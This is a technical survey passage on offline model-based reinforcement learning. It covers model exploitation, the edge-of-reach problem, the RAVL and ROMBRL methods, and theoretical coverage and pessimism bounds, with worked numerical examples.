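In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment in which the policy seems to start exploiting the model's errors during training. They fitted a dynamics model to the equivalent of a million steps from a partly trained policy, then optimised a new policy in it with no protection against errors. At first this worked well, often matching the best model-free offline methods of the time. After a few hundred steps of policy improvement, however, the real return could fall quickly on the hopper, halfcheetah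 and walker2d. An unstable optimiser might also cause such a fall, but exploitation is more likely because the same optimiser improved the policy almost steadily when rollouts ended wherever the model's predictions were uncertain.

The policy improved early in training even with an unprotected model, so an agent that stopped at the right moment would have had a good policy. But Kidambi and colleagues found the peak by testing the policy in the real simulator. The return in the model can't be used to find it, because that return is the optimiser's objective throughout training.

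### Hallucinated values

The telescoping lemma compares a policy's exact return in the model with its exact return in reality. An agent that trains a critic on synthetic transitions has only an estimate of the return in the model, and the model can corrupt this estimate by predicting states that do not exist.

*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee et al., 2020) illustrates this with BorderWorld, a grid surrounded by a border the agent can never enter. In almost every cell, moving west lowers the agent's horizontal coordinate by one. A neural network is likely to extend this rule to the cells beside the border and predict that the agent ends up inside it. The value of a border state is essentially arbitrary, because it comes from the value function's starting weights and whatever the function has learned about other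 states. The update still uses that value as a target for the adjacent real cell.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the best route from that cell reaches a reward of 1 on the fifth move. The correct value of the first move along that route is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. If the border state's value is initialized to 1, moving west appears to be worth 0.9, so the agent walks into the wall. Even an online agent can't correct the border state's value directly, because it can never get there. Unlike an offline agent, though, it can discover that moving west leaves it in place and retrain the model.

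The same thing can happen with states that exist but that the agent rarely visits. Aminmansour and colleagues hypothesize that updating real states towards the values of simulated ones impedes learning, and they compare four ways of using a model online. Longer rollouts with one-step updates may eventually repair a border state's value, if the model also predicts a way back into the grid. Updates that change only the real starting state, using a target several simulated steps ahead, never repair the border state's value. Their own method runs the model backwards from a real state to predict which states might have preceded it, then updates those predicted states towards the real state's value. If the prediction is wrong, the update mostly changes the value of a state that the agent will never visit.

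In BorderWorld, the earlier methods failed when the model was imperfect, but the backward method did not. The same pattern appeared in three standard tasks, though these are weaker evidence for the hypothesis because the backward method also carries rewards to earlier states faster, which could explain its better results. Backward models are also harder to specify because what probably came before a state depends on which policy was acting. Removing impossible states would not make every simulated value reliable, because bootstrapping from the last state of a short rollout can fail even with a perfect model.

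### Likelihood and return

A dynamics model is normally trained to maximise the likelihood of the recorded next states, an objective that does not weight errors by their effect on decisions. Suppose one model of the treatment is perfect except that it puts the risk of decline at 0.1 per cent instead of 0.5. A second model gets the risk right but gives an irrelevant event, such as which of two nurses is on duty, a probability of 60 per cent instead of 50. The second model loses about five times as much log-likelihood per step as the first, so maximum-likelihood training would select the first. Yet the first model predicts a return of 82 for a treatment whose true return is 33.8, which the second predicts exactly.

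The compounding experiments also show this. Lambert and colleagues included a baseline model that predicts zero for every state variable at every step. On their artificial systems, its long-range errors were comparable to those of the neural networks, but it would be useless for choosing actions because it predicts the same outcome for all of them.

Online methods can address the mismatch by adjusting the model so that the policy trained with it earns more in the environment. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, warn against doing this offline. Only the model's predicted return is available there, and adjusting the model to increase that return just makes its predictions more optimistic. They cite earlier comparisons in which adapting an offline model towards higher returns did worse than leaving it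 unchanged.

### Training the model against the policy

Chen and colleagues adapt the model in the opposite direction. Their method, ROMBRL, looks for the policy with the best return in the least favourable model that still fits the data:

max over π of [ min over T̂ in Φ of J(π, T̂) ]

Φ contains every model whose predictions for the recorded state-action pairs stay, on average, within a set distance of the best-fitting model's. After 200 recorded steps without a decline, for example, a 0.5 per cent risk of decline at each step is still compatible with the data, since at that risk 200 steps would pass without a decline 37 per cent of the time. The least favourable model in Φ would include at least that risk, so the treatment would no longer appear certain to yield 100.

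Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how far their policy falls short of any comparison policy, assuming that Φ contains the true dynamics. The bound still depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, but it no longer includes Ross and Bagnell's ratio for the learned policy, so the data don't need to cover the learned policy as well. If the learned policy visits a region with little data, the least favourable model can predict low returns there, which removes the incentive to visit it.

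In practice, neural networks only approximate this search. Alternating between improving the policy and worsening the model gave the lowest return of three versions on walker2d-medium. The best version adjusts the policy while accounting for how the model will respond and how the constraint on the model will tighten or loosen.

On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, ROMBRL averaged 92.8, slightly below the 95.9 of MOBILE, a leading model-based method. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods with random noise added to each state change in the test environment, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of that change. With this noise, ROMBRL scored 93.4, while MOBILE fell to 85.3 and the model-free EDAC fell from 93.0 to 68.3. Preparing for an unfavourable model therefore seems to have made ROMBRL more robust to noise, but slightly weaker without it. These are averages over three training runs,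 and a test with mild noise provides little evidence of what would happen if the model were badly wrong in some region.

### Repairing the model with human judgement

Neither pessimism nor adversarial training adds any information about what happens outside the data. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose getting some from people, who can often see that a simulated event is impossible without being able to demonstrate the right behaviour. A person compares two imagined transitions and says which is more realistic. The model then learns from the comparison through

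P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-probabilities that the model gives to the two transitions. Training on this formula makes the realistic transition more probable relative to the other. The question has to be about realism and not success. Asked which route through a maze is better, a person might choose the one that reaches the goal by passing through a wall, and the model would learn to allow it.

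RENEW uses most of its comparisons where an ensemble of models disagrees. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models of 10-by-10 mazes on 500 recorded transitions per ensemble member and then applied 1,600 comparisons. The share of correctly predicted transitions rose from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, against 93.2 per cent when they chose the comparisons without regard to disagreement. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 untargeted comparisons made the model worse, while targeted ones improved it. Comparisons are a poor substitute for data when a model must be learned from scratch, since it took about a million of them to reach an error similar to that from 1,000 real transitions.

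In these experiments, a program with access to the true dynamics answered every question in place of a person, and it never made a mistake or found two transitions too similar to judge. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured prediction error and ensemble disagreement but did not train policies in the repaired models. An accuracy of 97.2 per cent still leaves about one wrong transition in 36, and a single false gap in a wall can give a policy a shortcut. The approach suits errors that anyone can recognise, like a robot passing through a table. It would be harder to use on a model that slightly understates the risk of a drug, because the simulated patients would look entirely realistic.

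## Short rollouts and the states where they end

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave a leading method a perfect model, and its performance collapsed on most datasets. If model errors were the only danger in synthetic data, the agent should have done about as well as one that learns online. The researchers attribute the collapse to the length of the rollouts. Such methods simulate only a few steps at a time to keep model errors from compounding, so a rollout can end in a state whose value the critic uses in a target but never gets to correct.

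### Used in targets, never corrected

A five-step rollout produces five transitions, and the next state *s′* in the last one is where the simulation stopped. The episode hasn't ended, since the hopper would have kept moving, so the target still has to include γQ(s′, a′). Without that term, the agent would learn to ignore rewards after the fifth step. Often another rollout starts from *s′* or passes through it, the policy tries an action there, and the resulting transition corrects the estimate, but for some states this never happens.

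Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout and no policy can reach it any sooner. Let ρ_{t,π}(s) be the probability that policy π is in state *s* after *t* steps, starting from a recorded state. For rollouts of *k* steps in a deterministic model, *s* is edge-of-reach if

ρ_{k,π}(s) > 0 for some π, but ρ_{t,π}(s) = 0 for every π and every t < k

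Recorded states are never edge-of-reach, because rollouts start from them. In a stochastic model, almost any state has some tiny chance of occurring, so the definition uses a small probability threshold instead of zero. Simulating more rollouts of the same length doesn't help, because the definition depends only on the dynamics, the starting states and *k*. Mixing in real transitions doesn't help either, because none of them starts from an edge-of-reach state. Unlike the impossible border states that Aminmansour and colleagues studied, an edge-of-reach state may be possible in the real environment, and the model may predict it exactly.

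The paper's illustration has four states, A to D, and two rollouts, one ending in C and the other in D. Suppose that rollouts last two steps and A is the only recorded state. The first rollout could then run from A through B to C, and the second from A through C to D. Together they give the critic four transitions:

| Transition | Value it updates | Value in the target |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | A | B |
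| B to C | B | C |
| A to C | A | C |
| C to D | C | D |

The first rollout ends in C, but the second passes through it, so the transition from C to D updates C's value. D appears only in the last column, so no transition updates its value. Suppose no step gives any reward, so every true value is 0, but the network happens to value D at 100. With γ = 0.9, the value of C rises to 90 and the values of A and B rise to 81, so the agent moves toward D.

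In a *k*-step rollout, an error of ε in the last state's value can add γ^(k−t) · ε to the value at step *t*. At γ = 0.99, a five-step rollout passes 95 per cent of the error back to the recorded state it started from. The error may also grow without limit if the estimates for C and D rise together, as in the stay-or-jump example.

Rollouts remove the model-free critic's problem with unrecorded actions, because the current policy chooses the actions in both the training data and the targets. But the critic now has to extrapolate to the states where rollouts stop.

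### MOBILE with perfect dynamics

MOBILE penalises synthetic transitions when an ensemble of models gives differing estimates of their value. To isolate the effect of short rollouts, Sims and colleagues replaced only MOBILE's learned model with the true dynamics. The only remaining difference from online learning was that the agent trained on short rollouts from recorded states instead of full episodes. The table gives MOBILE's D4RL scores, first with the learned model and then with the true dynamics.

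| Body | medium | medium-replay | medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah | 74.6 → 72.2 | 71.7 → 72.2 | 108.2 → 84.9 |
| hopper | 106.6 → 17.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 112.6 → 6.1 |
| walker2d | 87.7 → 7.2 | 89.9 → 7.9 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

A score of 7.7 on walker2d-medium-expert is not far above what random actions earn. Halfcheetah mostly escaped, perhaps because its policies reach fewer edge-of-reach states or overrate them less, but the scores alone can't show why. (The true-dynamics results for halfcheetah-medium and halfcheetah-medium-replay are identical, including their reported spread of 4.1, so one of them may be a copying error.)

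The same result holds for any method whose only safeguard is a penalty for model uncertainty. MOPO's penalty depends on the spread that its models predict for the next state, MOReL's on the largest gap between two models' predictions, and MOBILE's on how much the models' value targets differ. With an exact, deterministic simulator, there is no spread or disagreement, so all three penalties are zero and the methods reduce to SAC trained on short rollouts. Sims and colleagues extend their conclusion to all existing model-based methods, but this experiment does not support so broad a claim. COMBO, for example, lowers value estimates directly, and that safeguard would still operate with a perfect model.

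Anyone with a perfect model would simulate full episodes instead of short rollouts, which would eliminate the problem. But the failure also occurs with imperfect models. On walker2d-medium-expert, Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions. MOPO's performance broke down as the predictions became more accurate, even though the researchers retuned its penalty weight. Improving a model while keeping the same rollout length may therefore lead to a worse policy.

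### Correcting 0.4 per cent of states

A much simpler task shows how the failure develops. The agent moves around a plane, and each action is a displacement added to its position. Each rollout starts at a random point in a square that extends 2 units from the centre in each direction. It follows the true dynamics for 10 steps, while a real episode lasts 30. If an action could move the agent at most 1 unit along each axis, nine steps would take it up to 11 units from the centre and ten steps up to 12. The edge-of-reach states would form a thin frame between those limits.

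The policy improved for the first 25 rounds of training. It then began to favor untried positions and actions whose values happened to be too high, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching the frame. No rollout could continue from there, so training never lowered the value estimates. They grew without limit, and the final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards.

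Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states. This changed the values of only 0.4 per cent of states over training, yet it solved the problem completely. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than the D4RL scores, because the intervention changes only the suspected cause. A general fault in the optimiser or the network would have remained. The intervention isn't a usable method, however, since an offline agent has no source of correct values.

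### Reach-Aware Value Learning

Their practical substitute, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains on rollouts but uses the lowest of several critics' estimates in every target, as SAC-N and EDAC do.

None of the critics trains on edge-of-reach states, so their value estimates there differ, and the lowest is usually well below the average. In the simple task, the critics' estimates varied much more at edge-of-reach states than at other states, and RAVL performed about as well as the version with the correct values.

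RAVL uses the same critics as EDAC, including the term that keeps them diverse, but trains them on different data. EDAC trains on recorded actions, so its critics disagree when the policy departs from those actions. Because RAVL trains on actions that the policy itself takes in the model, its critics disagree mainly about unfamiliar states, so the policy can act quite differently from the behaviour policy.

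RAVL mostly held up when Sims and colleagues replaced its learned model with the true dynamics:

| Body | medium | medium-replay | medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah | 78.7 → 76.4 | 74.9 → 77.3 | 102.1 → 109.3 |
| hopper | 90.6 → 101.6 | 103.1 → 101.1 | 110.1 → 107.2 |
| walker2d | 86.3 → 101.2 | 83.0 → 86.4 | 115.5 → 103.5 |

RAVL's average over these nine datasets rose from 93.8 to 96.0, while MOBILE's fell from 96.7 to 38.5. The comparison slightly favours RAVL, because the researchers retuned the weight of its diversity term for the true dynamics, raising it from 1 to 200 on walker2d-medium-expert. MOBILE had no equivalent setting to adjust, because its penalty was now zero whatever the weight. Even so, retuning is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 57 points.

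RAVL's advantage disappears when the agent has only a learned model, as it does in offline learning. Over 12 locomotion datasets RAVL averaged 77.3, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC, which uses no synthetic data. Adding synthetic transitions to EDAC's critics therefore made little difference on average, although RAVL beat EDAC by about 13 points on halfcheetah-medium and halfcheetah-medium-replay and lost to it by 11 on hopper-medium. RAVL does train faster than MOBILE, and the researchers estimate that its total running time is about 70 per cent shorter on most datasets.

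### Did earlier penalties work by accident?

Sims and colleagues also claim that earlier penalties, though designed to guard against model errors, worked mainly because they happened to discourage the policy from visiting edge-of-reach states.

Agents trained on short rollouts in a learned model, without any penalty, reached Q-values above 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, correct Q-values could be that large only if rewards were around 10⁸ per step, and they can't exceed 1,000 if no reward exceeds 10. The rewards in the rollouts averaged 4.89 on halfcheetah-medium, 2.37 on hopper-medium-replay and 3.96 on walker2d-medium-expert, close to the true averages of 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96.

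False rewards therefore can't explain the explosion. But the model's errors may still have done harm, because a model can predict ordinary rewards and be badly wrong about returns. In the earlier treatment example, the model overestimated the return by 66.2 only because it missed the risk of decline.

The other evidence is that MOPO's penalty tends to be higher where RAVL's critics disagree more. The correlation is 0.49 on hopper-medium-replay, 0.43 on walker2d-medium-expert and 0.27 on halfcheetah-medium. Even at 0.49, a linear relationship explains only about a quarter of the variation. Both quantities should also increase with distance from the data, so they would probably be correlated even if the penalty's main benefit were preventing model exploitation.

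Sims and colleagues acknowledge that edge-of-reach effects dominate on the main benchmark tasks because models of those tasks are highly accurate, and that the two problems could occur together elsewhere. Their experiment on V-D4RL, a benchmark in which the agent sees only images and must learn its own compact description of the state, supports this. RAVL did better there with an uncertainty penalty than without one. Its average score was 37.6, compared with 35.5 for the method it was built on, a small gain given how much the runs varied.

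Later experiments suggest that both problems are real. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents in learned models without an uncertainty penalty. They stopped each rollout when the models' disagreement exceeded a threshold. When the threshold was the highest disagreement in the dataset, rollouts often ran for hundreds of steps, which greatly discounts any error in the last state's value, and the average score over 12 locomotion datasets was 80.1. The average fell to 45.1 with the threshold at the 99th percentile and to 22.5 at the 90th.

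With a stricter threshold, the scores fell and the agents severely overestimated their Q-values. If model error had been the main problem, the scores should have risen, because a stricter threshold removes the model's least certain predictions. This shows that short rollouts also do harm in learned models, an effect Sims and colleagues had demonstrated most clearly with true dynamics. The drop may be exaggerated, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the longest rollouts.

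Removing the limit on rollout length can also expose the model errors it was meant to contain. In *ADM-v2*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of model MOPO uses for complete episodes of up to 1,000 steps. On hopper-medium, the score rose from 62.8 to 104.2, as one would expect if short rollouts had been limiting the agent. But on halfcheetah-medium it fell from 73.0 to −1.0, and the average over 12 datasets fell from 70.3 to 36.5. Their own model, which predicts several steps ahead directly and so feeds fewer of its predictions back into itself, averaged 87.6 with complete episodes, though they still used an uncertainty penalty.

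According to *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025), short rollouts also cause biases to accumulate on long tasks, because the critic needs many updates towards biased value estimates.

There may be further causes of failure. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) tested MBPO online with one-step rollouts. MBPO consistently beat SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated environments. But on six of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine, it never improved on a random policy. SAC learned those six tasks with the same settings and no synthetic data. The models were often poor on these tasks, and on the hopper ones their errors were larger than the quantities they were predicting. Yet a substantial performance gap remained after Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried to address both model error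 and overestimation. Synthetic data stopped these agents from learning even though they kept collecting real experience.

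## What a dataset can and cannot guarantee

Better networks and more careful training can reduce the errors described so far. But two different environments can produce exactly the same dataset, and however well an agent learns, it cannot tell from that data which environment produced it.

### Two worlds behind one dataset

The data in the stay-or-jump example record only "stay", which gives a reward of 1 each time, so staying forever has a discounted return of 10 at γ = 0.9. These records fit at least two worlds. In world A, jumping ends the episode with a reward of 0, so the best possible return is 10. In world B, jumping gives a reward of 2 and leads back to the same state, so jumping forever has a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

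Take any policy, and let T be the number of times it stays before its first jump (infinite if it never jumps). Those stays are worth 10(1 − 0.9ᵀ) in total. In world A the agent earns nothing more, so it falls short of the best return by 10 × 0.9ᵀ. In world B it earns 1 instead of 2 at each of those steps, so it falls short by at least 10(1 − 0.9ᵀ). The two losses add up to at least

10 × 0.9ᵀ + 10(1 − 0.9ᵀ) = 10

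If the policy is random, T varies, but it has the same distribution in both worlds because the agent's experience is the same in both until the first jump. The two losses sum to at least 10 for every T, so their averages do too. Every policy therefore loses at least 5 on average in one of the worlds. An agent that flips a coin once to decide whether to always stay or always jump loses exactly 5 on average in each.

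A million more records of "stay" would not help distinguish the two worlds, and neither would a dynamics model. Both worlds supply the same training data, so the same training procedure gives the same model, and its prediction for "jump" is wrong in at least one of them. That prediction depends on the network's architecture, starting weights and training method. An agent that trains on ten thousand synthetic jumps learns the consequences of those choices and gains no new evidence about jumping.

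### Assumptions that reach beyond the data

Extrapolation works when its assumptions are true. Smoothness is a weak but useful assumption. Suppose that a 10 mg dose lowered blood pressure by 8 points, and that changing the dose by 1 mg never changes the effect by more than 1 point. A 12 mg dose must then lower it by 6 to 10 points. For 30 mg, the possible effects run from a rise of 12 points to a fall of 28, too wide a range to be useful. Records of doses up to 10 mg can refute the assumed limit but can't confirm it, because they would be the same even if the drug turned toxic at 11 mg.

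Known physics allows much longer extrapolation. If a cart obeys Newton's second law and only its mass is unknown, one exact measurement of force and acceleration determines its response to every force. Where the physics is unknown, a learner can assume instead that the true dynamics belong to some family of models, known as a model class. Suppose the cart's position follows

s′ = s + b · a

with b unknown, and the data contain only actions between −1 and 1. If an action of 0.5 moves the cart by 1, then b = 2, and the model correctly predicts that an action of 10 will move it by 20.

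Now suppose the motor can't move the cart by more than 3 in one step. Every recorded transition is the same as before, and the fitted model still predicts held-out records perfectly. But an action of 10 moves the cart by 3, while the model predicts 20.

Extrapolation can fail even when the model class is right. If the cart has two controls, so that s′ = s + b₁a₁ + b₂a₂, and the behaviour policy always set a₁ = a₂, then the data determine only the sum b₁ + b₂. Any values of b₁ and b₂ with that sum fit equally well, so the effect of using one control alone is unknown.

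### Measuring coverage

Most of the theory measures coverage by the same ratio as Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for learned models. Let d^π(s, a) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends on a pair, and μ(s, a) the pair's share of the data. The concentrability coefficient of π is

C^π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

The coefficient equals 1 if the data match the policy exactly. If a policy always gives drug A, but only a tenth of the recorded patients in each condition received it, the coefficient is 10, provided the mix of conditions is the same under the policy as in the data. It is infinite if the policy ever uses a state-action pair that is missing from the data. In the stay-or-jump example, it is therefore 1 for always staying and infinite for any policy that jumps.

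Older guarantees required uniform coverage, meaning a limit on this coefficient for every policy. A hospital's records would then have to include every dangerous dose. Newer ones require coverage of only one good policy, usually an optimal one, whose coefficient is written C*. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares the best achievable worst-case losses after n episodes of H steps. Up to constants and logarithms, they are

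uniform coverage: √(H³ / (n · d_m))
coverage of an optimal policy: √(H³ · S · C* / n)

where d_m is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair and S is the number of states. If the rarest pair makes up one record in a million, 1/d_m is 1,000,000. With 100 states and C* = 10, S · C* is 1,000, so the second guarantee needs a thousandth as many episodes for the same loss. The rare pair no longer matters unless the optimal policy uses it.

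### Why one good policy is enough

An agent gets the second kind of guarantee by being pessimistic. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain this by splitting an agent's loss into two parts. Let ι(s, a) be the correct Bellman target for a pair minus the agent's estimate, so that ι is negative where the estimate is too high. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, then

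loss ≤ −Σ E_learned[ι] + Σ E_optimal[ι]

where the sums run over the steps of an episode, the first average follows the learned policy and the second follows an optimal one. The first term is the harder one to control, because a policy chosen for its high estimates tends to follow overestimates. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation.

A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) that is, with high probability, at least as large as the error in its estimated target. No estimate is then too high, the first term can't be positive, and the bound becomes

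loss ≤ 2 Σ E_optimal[Γ(s, a)]

Only the penalty along the optimal policy's path affects the bound on the agent's loss. Suppose the best treatment policy truly returns 60 and its pessimistic estimate is 52. The agent chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate, which must be at least 52. Since no estimate exceeds a policy's true return, the chosen policy returns at least 52. The loss is therefore at most 8, however little data there is on other treatments.

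The same argument works with any other policy in place of the optimal one. This matters because nobody can tell from the data whether they cover an optimal policy. They cover one in world A, where staying is optimal, but not in world B. In both worlds, a pessimistic agent that stays is guaranteed to do as well as the best policy the data cover.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show what happens without a penalty, even with almost ideal data. In their example the agent makes a single choice. The best action always pays ½, and the others pay 1 with probability ¼ and otherwise nothing. If the data contain one trial of a bad action and it happened to pay 1, an agent that trusts averages will choose that action. They prove that such an agent can lose almost 0.3 on average even when about 91 per cent of at least 500 records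 show the best action. Their remedy is to subtract

b(a) = √(log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)))

from each average, where N(a) is the number of records of the action, |A| the number of actions and δ the accepted probability of error. With two actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 after 900 records and 1.48 after one. The good action then scores 0.45 and the lucky one −0.48.

With this penalty, the loss shrinks in proportion to √(C*/N), where N is the size of the dataset, so halving the loss takes four times as much data. For longer tasks with S states and rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss below roughly

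√(S(C* − 1) / ((1 − γ)³N))

With 100 states, C* = 2, γ = 0.99 and a million transitions, this limit is 10, up to a constant, on returns of at most 100. Their own method needed up to 1/(1 − γ)² times as much data as the limit implies, which is 10,000 times as much at γ = 0.99. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, report that model-based algorithms now reach the statistical optimum for finite sets of states and actions, even when data are scarce, while standard versions of Q-learning fall short in some cases. Learning a model first therefore need not waste information. But these models are tables of transition frequencies, so data on one state-action pair provide no information about another.

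### Coverage when a model can generalise

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, prove a guarantee for models that do generalise. As in ROMBRL, their method picks the policy with the best return in the least favourable model that fits the data, and the models come from a class 𝓜. If 𝓜 contains the true dynamics, then with probability 1 − δ the loss relative to any comparison policy π is at most about

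(1 − γ)⁻² · √(C† · ln(|𝓜|/δ) / n)

where n is now the number of recorded transitions. C† replaces the concentrability coefficient. For each model in the class, it divides the model's average squared error along π's path by its average squared error on the data, and it takes the largest of these ratios. C† is small if every model that is wrong about π is also noticeably wrong about the data, because the data can then rule it out.

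This specifies precisely when extrapolation is legitimate. In the first cart example, a model with the wrong b also makes errors on the small recorded actions, so enough data will reveal the mistake. If the class also includes motors with a maximum step, some models agree on every recorded action but disagree about an action of 10, and C† is infinite for a policy that uses that action. The same is true of worlds A and B. Enlarging the class makes it more likely to contain the truth. The logarithm rises only from 14 to 21 between a million models and a billion, but C† can rise without limit.

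For several families of linear models, Uehara and Sun replace C† with a comparison of feature directions. In the cart example, with recorded actions spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average of a² is 1/3. A policy that always uses an action of 10 has an average of 100, so the ratio is 300. The data need not contain an action of 10, but the ratio is large because any error in b has ten times the effect at 10 that it has at 1. The ratio is infinite for a policy that uses only one of the two controls that always moved together.

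### Limits on the optimality of pessimism

In these theorems, "optimal" refers to worst-case loss. In the stay-or-jump example, always staying loses nothing in world A and 10 in world B, and always jumping does the reverse. Both have a worst-case loss of 10, so the cautious and reckless rules rank equally by this criterion. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) proves a general version for single choices with a fixed number of records per action. Rules that subtract a margin for uncertainty, add one or use none are all nearly optimal by worst-case loss, if the margin is suitably chosen.

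Staying has the better worst case, because it returns 10 in both worlds and jumping can return 0. Staying also never does worse than the behaviour policy. The case for pessimism therefore depends partly on wanting a guaranteed return or a safe improvement. A hospital would normally want that, but an agent that can tolerate the risk of a low return may reasonably choose otherwise.

Pessimism can also need more data than imitation. When more than half the records of a single decision show the best action, choosing the most common action has a loss that shrinks exponentially with the amount of data. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of their penalty is optimal both in this case and when the data are more mixed. For problems with at least two states and one decision in each, however, they show that the penalised method is optimal for every C*, up to logarithmic factors.

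### When good features are not enough

Continuous tasks have too many states for a table, so agents estimate Q-values from features. One might hope that the right features and varied data would be sufficient. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove otherwise. They assume that every policy's Q-values are exactly a weighted sum of d known features, and that the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. For a single decision, ordinary linear regression then finds the weights from a modest dataset. Over H steps, any algorithm may need on the order of

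(d/2)ᴴ

samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is ten billion. Errors in the value of one step enter the estimate for the step before and can grow by a constant factor each time. "Any algorithm" includes those that learn a dynamics model and simulate.

The hard examples have few states, so a dataset that covered every state and action would make them easy. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) therefore gives the learner the best dataset anyone could choose in advance, with the exact reward and transition probabilities for each state-action pair in it. Some problems still require about (1/(1 − γ))ᵈ pairs, which is again ten billion for γ = 0.99 and d = 5 features.

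Noise can't be responsible here, since the data contain none. The cause is bootstrapping. Suppose Q-values have the form φθ, with a known feature φ and an unknown weight θ, and a recorded action with φ = 0.9 gives no reward and leads to an action with φ = 1. At γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation is

0.9θ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 × θ

which holds for every θ. The learner knows this transition perfectly and has learned nothing about θ. An online agent can use what it sees to decide where to look next, and Zanette shows that some of these problems are easy for such an agent.

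Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that even uniform coverage in the stronger, state-by-state sense is not enough for efficient learning when the learner knows only that the true Q-function belongs to a given class. Their result extends to tasks of three steps.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, give an example with only four candidate Q-functions. They also assume Bellman completeness, which means that applying the Bellman update to a candidate always gives a function in the learner's class. The agent first chooses between two actions whose average rewards differ by a small amount Δ. Each action leads to its own large group of intermediate states and then to a final choice. Choosing correctly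 at the end earns the same final reward on either route, but the data contain the right final action for only one of them.

The agent therefore has to find out which first action leads to the familiar ending. The records are separate transitions, so it can either detect the difference in reward, which takes about 1/Δ² records, or find two records that share an intermediate state, which takes about √S. As S grows and Δ shrinks, the amount of data required grows without limit, even though C* is at most 2. The agent can know the possible values almost exactly and still not know which policy is safe to use.

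This is consistent with Uehara and Sun's theorem, which requires only partial coverage and a model class containing the true model. Here, that class would have to include every way of dividing the intermediate states between the two groups. The logarithm of its size, and therefore the data requirement, would grow in proportion to the number of states. Assuming a correct model class is stronger than assuming a correct class of Q-functions, and it leads to stronger guarantees.

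### The price of missing actions

A different bound concerns a dataset that covers nearly everything an optimal policy does. In their paper on MOReL, a method that ends rollouts where its models are unsure, Kidambi and colleagues let ε be the discounted share of time that an optimal policy spends on unrecorded pairs. They prove that, for γ of at least 0.95 and ε of at most (1 − γ)/log(1/(1 − γ)), there are problems in which every policy learned from the data loses at least

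R_max / (4(1 − γ)²) · ε / log(1/(1 − γ))

where R_max is the largest reward. At γ = 0.99, the largest permitted ε is about 0.0022, and the bound is then 1.2 R_max. The best possible return is 100 R_max, so the guaranteed loss is only about 1.2 per cent of it.

The bound comes from a problem in which the agent moves along a corridor of about 47 states, with a reward only at the far end. The agent starts at the far end in 95 per cent of episodes and at the near end in the rest. The data cover collecting the reward and taking the first step along the corridor, but not getting through the middle. An agent that starts at the near end and never gets through loses about 63 R_max. Averaged over all episodes, the loss is about 3 R_max, so the bound is somewhat lower than the loss in this example.

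The number is small because the optimal policy hardly ever takes an unrecorded action. In world B it takes one at every step, and the two-worlds argument gives a loss of at least 5 in one of the two worlds, where the best return is 10 or 20. The corridor shows that a small gap in coverage causes a loss that no algorithm can avoid, even with unlimited records of the covered pairs.

Kidambi and colleagues call MOReL nearly optimal because, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the upper limit on its loss matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. At γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the upper limit is 43 R_max, which is still 37 times the lower bound.

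### Changing only what the counts support

Someone who already has an acceptable policy may care more about avoiding a worse one than about finding the optimal one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche et al., 2017) presents a method for this called SPIBB. It fits a model to the data and plans in it, but departs from the behaviour policy only where the data contain enough records.

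The user sets a minimum count, N∧. For any state-action pair with fewer records, the new policy keeps the behaviour policy's probability. It gives the remaining probability in each state to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records. Suppose doctors prescribe drugs A, B and C for a condition with probabilities of 50, 35 and 15 per cent, and the records of 40 patients match, with 20 given A, 14 given B and 6 given C. If N∧ is 10 and the drugs' estimated values are 50, 60 and 70, the new policy gives B to 85 per cent of patients. It keeps C at 15 per cent despite its higher estimated value, because six records are too few to justify using it more.

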